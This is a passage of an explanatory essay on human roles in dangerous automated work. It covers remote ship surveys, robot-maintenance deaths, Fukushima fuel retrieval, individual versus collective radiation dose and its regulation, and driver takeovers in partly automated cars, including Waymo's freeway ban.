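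To get that close, people climb inside tanks that may be several storeys high. They can fall, and the air can kill them without warning, because rusting steel uses up oxygen and cargo residues may give off poisonous gas. A colleague who rushes in to help may collapse as well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,030 deaths from injuries in confined spaces between 2011 and 2018, nearly 130 a year. The total covers all kinds of American workplaces, so ship surveyors can account for only a small part of it, and it leaves out most of the world's seafarers.

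The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has addressed both the hazard of entering enclosed spaces on ships and the need to enter them. In June 2025 it approved revised recommendations for entering these spaces, according to *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)* by DNV, a classification society (a body that checks ships against technical standards). In May 2026 it adopted amendments that allow remote inspection techniques in close-up surveys, which take effect on 1 January 2028, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026).

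The amendments define a remote inspection technique as a way to survey any part of the structure without the attending surveyor having physical access to it. Drones would qualify, as would crawlers, which are robots that climb over the steel. DNV distinguishes these techniques from remote surveys, in which the surveyor need not come to the ship. A surveyor who uses a drone still attends, but may be able to watch the pictures from outside the tank. ABS's *Brief* (2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee agreed in July 2026 on a coding system to show which other kinds of survey are eligible to be done remotely.

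The new rules come with conditions. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, mentions in its *MSC 111 meeting summary* certification for the firms that operate the equipment, limits on its use, and safeguards to keep inspections equivalent to traditional ones. Lloyd's Register's *SDC 11 summary report* describes the techniques as support for surveyors. How much danger the techniques remove will depend largely on which tanks the limits exclude.

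An earlier draft, in the *Report of the Correspondence Group* (2024) from IACS, the international association of classification societies, shows how such limits could leave people to inspect the worst places. Members of the drafting group still disagreed about much of it. The draft would have barred remote techniques from ballast tanks with protective coating in less than good condition, and from ships with a recorded history of structural damage. It would also have barred them after a ship's third renewal survey, at roughly 15 years of age, unless the ship's country of registration agreed.

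These exclusions are sensible in that old and corroded ships are more likely to have serious defects, so a missed defect is a greater threat to the crew. But a corroded tank is also a dangerous place to send a surveyor, since rust weakens ladders and platforms and uses up oxygen. Under the draft, drones would have worked in the younger, better-kept ships while people kept climbing into the old and corroded ones. This closely fits the general argument about human control, because the draft's requirement for a person was strictest where both the stakes and the danger to that person were high.

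### Deaths around robots

Robots also create work for people, who have to clean, repair and unjam them. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for deaths involving robots and found 41. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker.

At least 24 of the 41 workers died during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those it was unjamming, troubleshooting or cleaning a sensor. Layne also recounts an earlier investigation into the death of a worker who was crushed when a laser-guided forklift restarted while the worker was trying to remove debris from it.

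These numbers probably understate how dangerous each hour of maintenance is, because robots spend much more time in production than under repair. If maintenance made up 5 percent of the hours people spent near robots (an invented figure), an hour of maintenance would have been about 27 times as deadly as any other hour.

Maintenance was involved in 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second. Robots may have taken over more of the routine work and left people to deal with the faults. But the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so officials may just have mentioned maintenance more often. With so few deaths, chance could also explain part of the rise. Total deaths stayed fairly steady while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests each robot became less dangerous.

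Korean injury data also support this. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents in which robots injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent. Another 46 percent happened while the robot was operating, but typically during abnormal jobs, such as removing foreign matter without stopping the robot properly.

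Newer American studies deal mostly with injuries that people survived. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, one of them for a death. Claims fell by 51 percent over the period. About three quarters involved people who worked with a robot in a shared space, and industrial machinery mechanics made only about 5 percent. Everyday work beside robots may therefore cause many of the minor injuries, even if maintenance causes most of the deaths. But operators who are not mechanics also clear jams, so the mechanics' share may understate the injuries from maintenance. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, mainly breaking people's legs and feet.

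None of this is good evidence that restrictions on autonomy kill people, because workers went within the robot's reach when it had jammed or needed attention, and no rule had stopped it from fixing itself. The pattern is not limited to robots. Asia Business Daily's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures* reports that about 54 percent of accidents in which Korean factory machines trapped workers occurred during repair, cleaning and other non-routine work. That is close to the 59 percent of robot deaths in Layne's study that involved maintenance.

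For traditional industrial robots, Layne recommends guarded areas, a complete power shutdown, and lockout, which means locking the power off so nobody can restart the machine while someone is inside. The ability to stop a machine is part of human oversight, and here it protects the person who uses it.

### Melted fuel at Fukushima Daiichi

Some of the most hazardous tasks left to people are at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011. Nobody can safely approach the melted fuel, so the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has to retrieve it remotely. In its first trial, in 2024, TEPCO used a remotely controlled telescopic device with a gripper on the end. The device entered reactor 2 through an opening in the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor. But workers had to prepare the equipment and connect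 the pipes that pushed it in. They worked close to the containment vessel in protective suits and full-face masks, and could stay only for short periods because of the radiation.

On 22 August 2024 TEPCO halted the attempt because workers arranging the push pipes by hand had put them in the wrong order. The retrieval began again in September but stopped when cameras on the device failed to send pictures, and replacing them meant more work near the containment. On 7 November the team finished retrieving a sample of about 0.7 grams. Its radiation measured roughly 0.2 millisieverts per hour at 20 centimetres, far below TEPCO's limit of 24 for bringing the sample out. A second small sample followed in April 2025. The three reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris.

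Connecting a few pipes in order would be easy in a workshop, but at Fukushima the radiation made it hard because workers had to wear masks and suits and to hurry. Bainbridge's operators, by contrast, struggled because automation had taken away their practice. Mistakes and breakdowns kept the Fukushima workers near the containment for longer, which increased their doses. They needed a machine that could assemble and repair the equipment, and more autonomy in the gripper would not have helped them.

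### Would these rules outlast a perfect sensor?

The main reason for the inspection rules is caution about weak sensors rather than concern about autonomy. FHWA defends arm's-length inspection as a way to find small cracks, and it accepts sonar as far as the evidence supports it. Using a drone also need not take any decision away from people, since an engineer can study its pictures in an office and still decide whether the bridge should stay open.

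If a drone could detect everything a person can by sight, sound or touch, though, there would be no reason to send a diver to look for small defects or an inspector within arm's length of a steel beam. But the arm's-length rule would still apply, because it specifies how close the inspection must be, not how small a crack it must find. So would the rule against replacing inspectors, which already covers proven technology. Inspectors would have to keep climbing for no benefit until officials amended the regulations.

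The IMO's rules for ships could adapt more easily to better sensors if they require only that remote techniques match a traditional inspection. The exclusions in the 2024 draft would not have adapted, because they depended on the ship's age, coating and history, however good the sensor was. The draft also required a traditional survey wherever a remote technique revealed damage that the surveyor thought needed attention. A better sensor would find more damage, so people could have had to enter tanks more often. Drafters could avoid this by requiring entry only when a person could settle something the sensor had left uncertain.

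A perfect sensor would make little difference to the other tasks left to people. It could show why a robot had jammed, but somebody would still have to reach in and free the part. At Fukushima, it might have revealed sooner that the pipes were in the wrong order, but workers would still have had to rearrange them.

Some reasons for keeping people involved do not depend on detection. Bainbridge expected that automated systems would always include people, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Drivers might well feel uneasy about a bridge that no engineer had visited for ten years. An engineer could probably ease much of that concern by examining the drone's findings and signing the report from an office. If the public still insisted on a visit, inspectors would risk their lives to reassure people without making the bridge safer.

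## Total danger and danger per person

An employer who automates most of a dangerous job may say that it has become safer, while the worker who still does the rest says that it has become more dangerous. Both can be right, because the employer is talking about total risk and the worker about individual risk. Total risk is the expected harm added up over everyone involved in a job. Individual risk is the chance of harm to one particular person, usually the most exposed.

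Radiation protection specialists measure both total danger and danger per person. An individual dose is the radiation one person receives, in millisieverts (mSv). The collective dose is the sum of everyone's individual doses, in person-millisieverts. Two people who receive 5 mSv each have the same collective dose as ten people who receive 1 mSv each.

Suppose ten workers at a nuclear plant each receive 2 mSv on a job, or 20 person-mSv in total. The plant then buys a robot that does most of the work, and one worker does the last step and receives 12 mSv. The collective dose has fallen by 40 percent, but the highest individual dose has risen sixfold.

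The manager could instead share the last step among four workers. Each would receive 3.5 mSv, and the collective dose would rise from 12 to 14 person-mSv because each has to walk in and out through the radiation. By these figures, each worker receives about 0.67 mSv from the walk, and the work itself adds about 11.33 person-mSv in total, however many people share it. If *n* people share the work equally, each receives about 0.67 + 11.33/*n* mSv.

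| Arrangement (invented figures) | Highest individual dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, no robot | 2 | 20 |
| Robot and one worker | 12 | 12 |
| Robot and four workers | 3.5 | 14 |
| Robot and ten workers | 1.8 | 18 |

If all ten workers shared the last step, each would face less danger than before the robot arrived. The sixfold rise therefore came from giving the whole step to one person, which using the robot did not require.

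Rotating workers creates another problem, because people are slow at tasks they rarely do. If lack of practice made the ten workers take 50% longer on the last step, each would receive about 2.4 mSv and the collective dose would be nearly 24 person-mSv, both higher than before the plant bought the robot.

### When collective dose is a poor guide to harm

Collective dose measures total harm accurately only if the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. This assumption is called the linear no-threshold model. In a proposed rule of July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reaffirmed it as the best consensus model available, while accepting that it is uncertain at very low doses. The NRC uses an estimate of about 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for each millisievert, which is likely cautious. On that estimate, the lone worker's chance of a fatal cancer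 from the job is 6 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for each of the original ten workers. Expected deaths fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 jobs.

The result would change if there were a dose below which radiation caused no cancer. According to an analysis cited by the NRC, any such threshold is unlikely to be higher than 10 mSv. If it were 10 mSv, and the workers had no other exposure, the original ten workers would have had no cancer risk from their 2 mSv each, while the lone worker might have some from 12 mSv. If so, the robot would have increased the total harm even though it reduced the collective dose.

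### Limits on individual risk

An employer who looked only at the total could justify giving one person a very large dose to spare many people small ones. Limits on individual doses rule this out. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends limiting workers to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, and to 50 mSv in any single year. Its limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. The United States has the same public limit but allows workers 50 mSv every year. The lone worker in the example could do the last step eight times in five years under the international limits, and twenty times under the American limit.

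The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards allow emergency workers to exceed a dose of 50 mSv to save a life, to prevent serious injury or a catastrophe, or to avert a large collective dose. The guidance value for saving a life is 500 mSv, which volunteers may exceed only if they understand the danger to themselves and the benefit to others clearly outweighs it. For averting a large collective dose, the guidance value is 100 mSv, so the standards allow one person to take more risk to reduce the total, but much less than they allow for saving a life.

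Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies similar limits to all kinds of fatal risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that any substantial category of workers should face for a large part of their working lives, except for "fairly exceptional groups". Bomb disposal technicians would be an obvious candidate for this exception. The limit is 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who are exposed to a danger for the sake of society as a whole. HSE regards a yearly risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures are guidelines, not rigid rules.

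The radiation limits and HSE's figures are fairly consistent. By the NRC's cancer estimate, a dose of 20 mSv carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer, and 1 mSv a 1 in 20,000 chance. Unlike a fall, which kills at once, the cancer would usually take years to appear.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because risks even in hazardous industries are well below them. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died from accidents at work. But an average can hide one person's much higher risk. If 99 employees of a firm each face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and one specialist faces 1 in 500, the firm's average is about 1 in 33,000. That is lower than the average for construction, but the specialist's risk is twice HSE's limit.

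### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when those risks are already under a limit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the meaning to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, an employer could refuse to spend £1 million to save five people from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

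ALARP is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test because an employer may have to pay for a precaution even when it costs more than it is worth. HSE adds that the cost can exceed the benefit by more when the initial risk is larger. A worker left alone with a very dangerous step therefore has a stronger claim to an expensive robot than ten workers who each face a small risk, even if the robot would prevent the same total harm in either case.

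### American radiation rules in 2025 and 2026

The American rules have a similar principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. It requires employers to reduce doses as far as is reasonable, even when they are already under the limit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider it. In response, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to remove ALARA from its regulations but leave the dose limits unchanged.

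The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as the expected dose rises. Employers would still have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those who might receive more than 5 mSv. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the agency argues that people have read ALARA as a demand to reduce doses with no reasonable stopping point. Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026) reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical or practical basis for the change.

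There is some reason to worry that doses will rise. The NRC says workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limits, and credits this to precautions that employers generally based on ALARA. But *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, does not expect major changes at existing large reactors. The final rule is planned for 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

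The proposal could directly affect decisions about robots. The NRC plans guidance under which an employer could reject a precaution, such as shielding or robotics, if it cost more than a reasonable sum for the collective dose it averted. The agency's example is $5,200 per person-rem, or $520 per person-mSv, in 2014 dollars. In the invented example, a second robot that took over the last step would avert 12 person-mSv, so the employer could refuse to pay more than $6,240 per job for it.

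That calculation depends only on the total dose, so the second robot would be worth $6,240 whether one worker received the 12 mSv or a hundred workers shared it. Sharing the step among four workers would count as a loss of $1,040, because it adds 2 person-mSv. Under this test, the most exposed worker's dose would get no special weight until it approached a limit. British employers, by contrast, could not refuse the second robot just because it cost slightly more than the harm it prevented.

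The Department of Energy has its own radiation rules, and reports conflict on whether it has dropped ALARA. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled a memo on 9 January 2026 to drop the principle. A week later, a spokesperson denied that the department had removed or modified it, according to *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). By July, McDermott was reporting that the department had already stopped using it.

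The memo's wording may explain part of the disagreement. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections Requiring Controls* (2025) quotes an unsigned version that would remove ALARA from the regulation on workers only after a formal rulemaking. The department could therefore have dropped ALARA from its internal directives while the regulation still contained it.

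### Sending only one person

Bomb disposal teams deliberately concentrate danger when they allow only one person near the bomb. This reduces expected deaths if a companion would add a potential victim without making the job much safer. Suppose a lone technician has a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of dying on a visit, and a companion's help would lower this to 1 in 1,000 for each of them (invented figures). Sending two people would then lead to 2 expected deaths per 1,000 visits, compared with 1.5 for sending one. In this example, the rule saves lives overall but leaves the technician in more danger than they would be with help.

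If working alone more than doubled the technician's risk, the rule would increase expected deaths. With a risk of 3 in 1,000 alone and 1 in 1,000 each together, sending two people would make the technician safer and reduce expected deaths from 3 to 2 per 1,000 jobs.

Radiation is different because workers can divide the dose by dividing the work. Sending one worker instead of four in the earlier example avoids only the 2 person-mSv that the other three would receive while walking in and out, and it more than triples the highest individual dose. Keeping someone out is a clear gain only if that person would not be doing any of the work, as with a supervisor who could watch equally well through a camera.

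Managers can also miss an increase in danger under a one-person rule if they count how many people are in danger at a time but ignore how often they go. If two technicians could carry their tools to a bomb in one trip but a lone technician needs three, the rule replaces two individual approaches with three. Only one person is in danger at a time, but the total danger may have risen by half.

### Danger over a whole year

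The danger to a specialist depends on how often they do a task as well as on the risk each time. In the earlier invented example, the risk of death from one ship survey was 59 in a million. It fell to 50 in a million when a drone took over the holds and left the surveyor only the hour in the ballast tank. Suppose that before the drone, four surveyors did ten surveys a year each. Each surveyor's yearly risk was then 590 in a million, or about 1 in 1,700.

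The drone saves so much time that the company now keeps one surveyor to do all forty surveys. Each survey is about 15 percent safer than before, and so is the year's work. But the remaining surveyor's yearly risk of being killed is 2,000 in a million, or 1 in 500. That is more than three times what it was, and twice HSE's limit. Over twenty years, the risk would be about 4 percent. If the company kept all four surveyors in rotation, each would face a yearly risk of 500 in a million, slightly less than before the drone.

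An employer can notice this only by keeping records for each person. Radiation workers wear dosimeters, which add up their exposure. Nothing similar exists for falls or explosions, but a company could record how many hours each surveyor spends in tanks, and a bomb squad could record how many times each technician walks up to a device. The records would have to transfer when people change jobs, or a specialist's total could restart at zero with every new employer.

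The NRC's proposal would make it easier to rely on one radiation specialist. Employers sometimes bring in extra workers to keep everyone under the annual limit, which the agency says can take more time and money than the risk justifies. The proposal would let a worker receive up to twice the limit, or 100 mSv, in a year by using allowance left over from the previous four years. The employer would have to approve the dose in writing beforehand and explain the risks to the worker. Existing rules permit such doses in exceptional circumstances, but no employer has used this exception since it began in 1991, probably because of the paperwork.

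The NRC reasons that annual limits exist to control long-term risk, so a worker who has received little in the past can safely receive more now. The extension would keep the five-year maximum at 250 mSv but let an employer use it faster. Someone who had received 10 mSv in each of the previous four years could receive about 100 mSv in each of the next two.

Nicole Martinez, a radiation protection specialist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that she did not see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. The existing exception requires employers to check a worker's lifetime record, while the new one would require them to look back only four years. Her objection applies most strongly to the retained specialist, who may have done the most dangerous step for decades.

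## Driving: taking back control at short notice

The driver of a partly automated car may get only a few seconds' warning of danger, perhaps while watching a film, whereas a nuclear plant worker can know weeks ahead which hour of a job will be dangerous. Unlike bomb technicians and ship surveyors, most drivers would be in the vehicle anyway, so giving them control does not usually bring them closer to the hazard. But it can make a crash more or less likely, which also affects the other people in and around the car.

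### Automation levels

Engineers classify automated driving by levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises throughout and remains fully responsible. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's level 2 system for the iX3 lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must stay attentive and ready to steer.

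At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away. The driver must still be available to take control on request, as People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) explains. At level 4, the car needs no human fallback and must bring itself to a safe stop if it cannot continue, but it still works only in the places and conditions its makers have prepared it for. Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, are the best-known example.

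A level 2 driver is "on the loop", while a level 3 driver has stopped watching and is more like a doctor on call. Either may have to perform a takeover, the return of driving from the automated system to a person in the vehicle. The level 3 driver should get an alert before a takeover, but the level 2 driver may get none, because software that misreads the road often cannot detect its own error.

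### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a level 3 car on a motorway approaches roadworks that its software cannot handle. The car detects this and sounds an alert. The driver puts down a phone, looks up, and gets their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. They then have to work out which lane is closing and whether the next one has a gap, decide whether to brake or change lane, and act. These steps overlap, and people can be holding the wheel before they understand what is in front of them.

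Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the alert and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 percent. Liang and colleagues prefer this measure to timing how long the driver takes to get physically ready, because getting ready is largely a reflex and varies little between situations.

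The time budget is how long the car gives the driver before the system reaches its limit. The part left after the takeover time is the "takeover buffer", in which the driver has to finish braking or steering. A driver who uses 3 seconds of a 7-second budget has 4 seconds left to deal with the roadworks. If the takeover time is longer than the budget, the buffer is negative and the car reaches the roadworks before the driver has begun to act.

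At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second, so even a quick takeover uses up a lot of road.

| Speed | Distance in 3 seconds | Distance in 7 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 95 km/h | 79 m | 185 m | 264 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 253 m | 361 m |

How far ahead a car can detect a problem also limits how early it can alert the driver. Liang and colleagues calculate that giving the driver 7 seconds to take over at 120 km/h requires the car to detect the problem at least 233 metres ahead. They believe current sensors can do this, but giving drivers more time may require better sensors, or warnings from other vehicles and roadside equipment.

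### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at level 2 or higher. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and combined both approaches in one statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Age made no consistent difference.

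These means averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. They also cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably company test drivers already watching the road, so the lower figure does not mean that ordinary owners would be as quick.

A later review of 51 studies also linked alerts to faster takeovers, with times about 65 percent shorter. But it linked urgent requests to times about 37 percent longer, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for urgent situations. Researchers may be using "urgent" to mean different things, such as the tone of the alert or the closeness of the obstacle. The review also linked heavy traffic to faster takeovers, but in one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, young drivers with nothing else to do took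 over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

### The slowest drivers

Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because drivers who are slow to take over are the most likely to crash. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing much more time than average.

Suppose takeover times follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a mean of 2.8. These figures are invented, but they are close to the experimental averages. About 1 driver in 12 would take more than 5 seconds, 1 in 50 more than 7 seconds, and 1 in 360 more than 10 seconds. If a manufacturer's cars made a million handovers a year and gave drivers 7 seconds to take over, the driver would miss the deadline in about 20,000 of them, even though the average driver would have more than 4 seconds to spare. An engineer who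 assumed a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and spread would expect fewer than 3,000.

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the spread of takeover times rise together, so distractions are more dangerous than their effect on the mean suggests. In the invented example, if watching a film doubled every driver's takeover time, the share who needed more than 7 seconds would rise from 2 percent to 25 percent.

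### Quick takeovers and good takeovers

A driver can turn the wheel within two seconds and still steer into a car in the next lane. Liang and colleagues conclude that short time budgets produce quick but poor takeovers, because people over-react. The review of 51 studies linked shorter takeover times to harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Emergencies cause both haste and crashes, so this link does not mean that drivers would be safer if they took longer.

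Researchers have most often tested a time budget of 7 seconds. But in a 2013 experiment at 120 km/h, drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of what was happening around them. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds across the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare. On average, drivers in those experiments took over in 2.65 seconds and had a buffer of 6 seconds left, so they needed more than twice as long to deal with the situation as to start acting.

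Drivers also take longer to start to act when they have more time. In one experiment, they took an average of 2.07 seconds with a 3-second time budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one. The researchers recommended a budget of 15 seconds, even though drivers started to act within 3.5 seconds on average under every budget they tested.

A very long time budget can also be dangerous, because drivers who are alerted well before any visible problem may take the alert for a false alarm and ignore it. The right length also depends on speed. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

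Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adapt the time allowed for taking back control to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs, for example from their gaze, hands and heart rate, and add a buffer. Researchers have already made such predictions with neural networks, though it is hard to explain how the networks arrive at them. The method would save the most lives if it recognised the slowest drivers, but it would have the fewest examples of them to learn from.

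Much of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where volunteers know researchers are testing them and expect something to happen before the session ends. People who had already been through one takeover reacted faster, which suggests that this expectation matters. An owner might use the system for months without an alert, and could be half asleep or as out of practice as Bainbridge's plant operators when one came. But simulators may also make people look worse than they are, since volunteers can't die in a simulated crash and so have less reason to be careful.

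### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets international requirements for automated lane keeping systems, the type of level 3 system that Mercedes and BMW have sold. According to a summary from MarkLines, an automotive information service, the system must handle every situation while it is driving, including failures, without endangering the people in the car or other road users. The driver can override it at any time.

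When the system needs the driver to take back control, it issues a "transition demand". Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must switch off at once. If the driver does not respond properly, the car must be able to stop by itself.

The car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand begins before starting this stop, although it may start sooner after a severe fault. At 130 km/h it would travel 361 metres in those 10 seconds. If it then braked at a steady 4 metres per second squared, it would need another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop, for a total of 524 metres. If a problem is predictable, such as the end of a motorway, the car can issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. It has no such warning when a ladder falls off the lorry in front, so it has to brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

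A driver who sleeps through the demand should therefore end up in a stationary car rather than a crash. But stopping in a motorway lane is not safe, because a lorry may hit the car from behind. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes and on the automatic stop, known as a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that can change lanes by itself has a better chance of getting out of the traffic before it stops.

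The automatic stop protects less against a bad response than against no response. Because drivers can always override the system, someone who wakes in a panic and grabs the wheel may replace a sound manoeuvre with a dangerous one.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The two companies that pioneered level 3 in Europe have withdrawn it from their newest cars. In February 2026, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered it in Germany, according to heise. BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's at up to 95 km/h. Mercedes had already left level 3 out of the updated S-Class, released in January, and also dropped it from the updated EQS. BMW followed with the updated 7 Series. BMW was still not offering level 3 in November, although development continued, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026).

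Both companies blamed weak demand. BMW charged about €6,000 for a system that did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. Its development chief, Joachim Post, said demand was too low for BMW to make a profit, BMWBLOG reports. BMW's level 2 system for the iX3 costs €1,450 and works at more than twice the speed.

Mercedes's system was similarly limited in the United States, where WardsAuto reports that it worked only in California and Nevada and only up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, has admitted that the system was of limited practical use, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mercedes now plans to skip level 3 and mass-produce level 4 systems after 2030. Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Peugeot, shelved its own level 3 system in 2025 before selling any cars with it, citing high cost, complex testing and limited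 consumer interest, according to S&P Global (2026).

None of these companies gave dangerous takeovers as its reason, but the takeover problem probably affected their sales indirectly. Handovers can be made safer by letting the system drive only slowly, on simple roads and in good weather, but those limits left buyers with an expensive feature they could rarely use. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved".

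Mercedes accepted full responsibility for accidents that happened while its level 3 system was driving, whereas a level 2 system leaves responsibility with the driver. The manufacturer can therefore sell a level 2 system for use on many more roads at less legal risk.

China is moving cautiously in the other direction. It approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025. One of them, BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, has run as a pilot fleet on set routes since January 2026 and had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, People's Daily Online reports. That is very little for a safety record, since an average motorist might drive as far in ten or fifteen years. A second batch of approvals is under way, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026), and Volkswagen wants the technology ready by 2027.

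Chinese manufacturers are also testing at higher speeds. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD already has several vehicles on the road under its permit. According to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), a mandatory national standard will cover level 3 and level 4 systems from 1 July 2027, including how they interact with the people in the vehicle.

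Drivers in Europe still have to take over from the car after the retreat from level 3. Someone who exchanges a level 3 BMW for a newer one with level 2 can no longer read a book in a traffic jam and has to supervise the car continuously at up to 130 km/h. An advantage of level 2 is that the driver is already looking at the road. But the driver may have to notice a failure without an alert, and people are bad at watching for rare events for long periods.

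### Cars with nobody at the wheel

A level 4 car avoids the takeover problem by having no fallback driver. Waymo has by far the largest record of driving without one. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

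This is strong evidence that a car with no one on board to take over can be safer than ordinary drivers. The total is large, and the difference is too big to be chance. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it uses for comparison. A fair comparison would use drivers on the same streets at the same hours, not a national average that included icy country roads.

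The figure is also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average driving would lead to only about three deaths over the distance in Waymo's analysis, and a number that small could easily double or halve by chance.

The analysis also does not compare a driverless car with the same car plus a person ready to take over. That person might prevent some of the remaining crashes and cause others. An excellent average can also hide a serious weakness in one kind of situation, just as a firm's average risk can hide the danger to one specialist.

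On 11 November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways. The department found that these operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

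Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second freeway pause of the year. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its taxis kept running on city streets.

The injury figures cover all of Waymo's driving, so these incidents do not refute them. But the incidents involved a situation that most human drivers would recognise immediately. The road workers behind the cones were probably in the most danger, and they had no say in whether the car needed a driver.

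### When a handover makes people safer

A handover reduces danger if the driver is likely to do better than the car would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets 10,000 situations it cannot drive through. If the car always stopped by itself, it would crash in 4 of them. If the driver always took over in time, it would crash in 1. If the driver were always late and the car had no automatic stop, it would crash in 100.

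If 2 percent of drivers were late to take over, handing over without an automatic stop would lead to about 3 crashes, 2 of them caused by the late drivers. That is still slightly better than never asking the driver to take over. But if films or phones made 25 percent of drivers late, there would be about 26 crashes, and handing over would be far more dangerous than letting the car stop.

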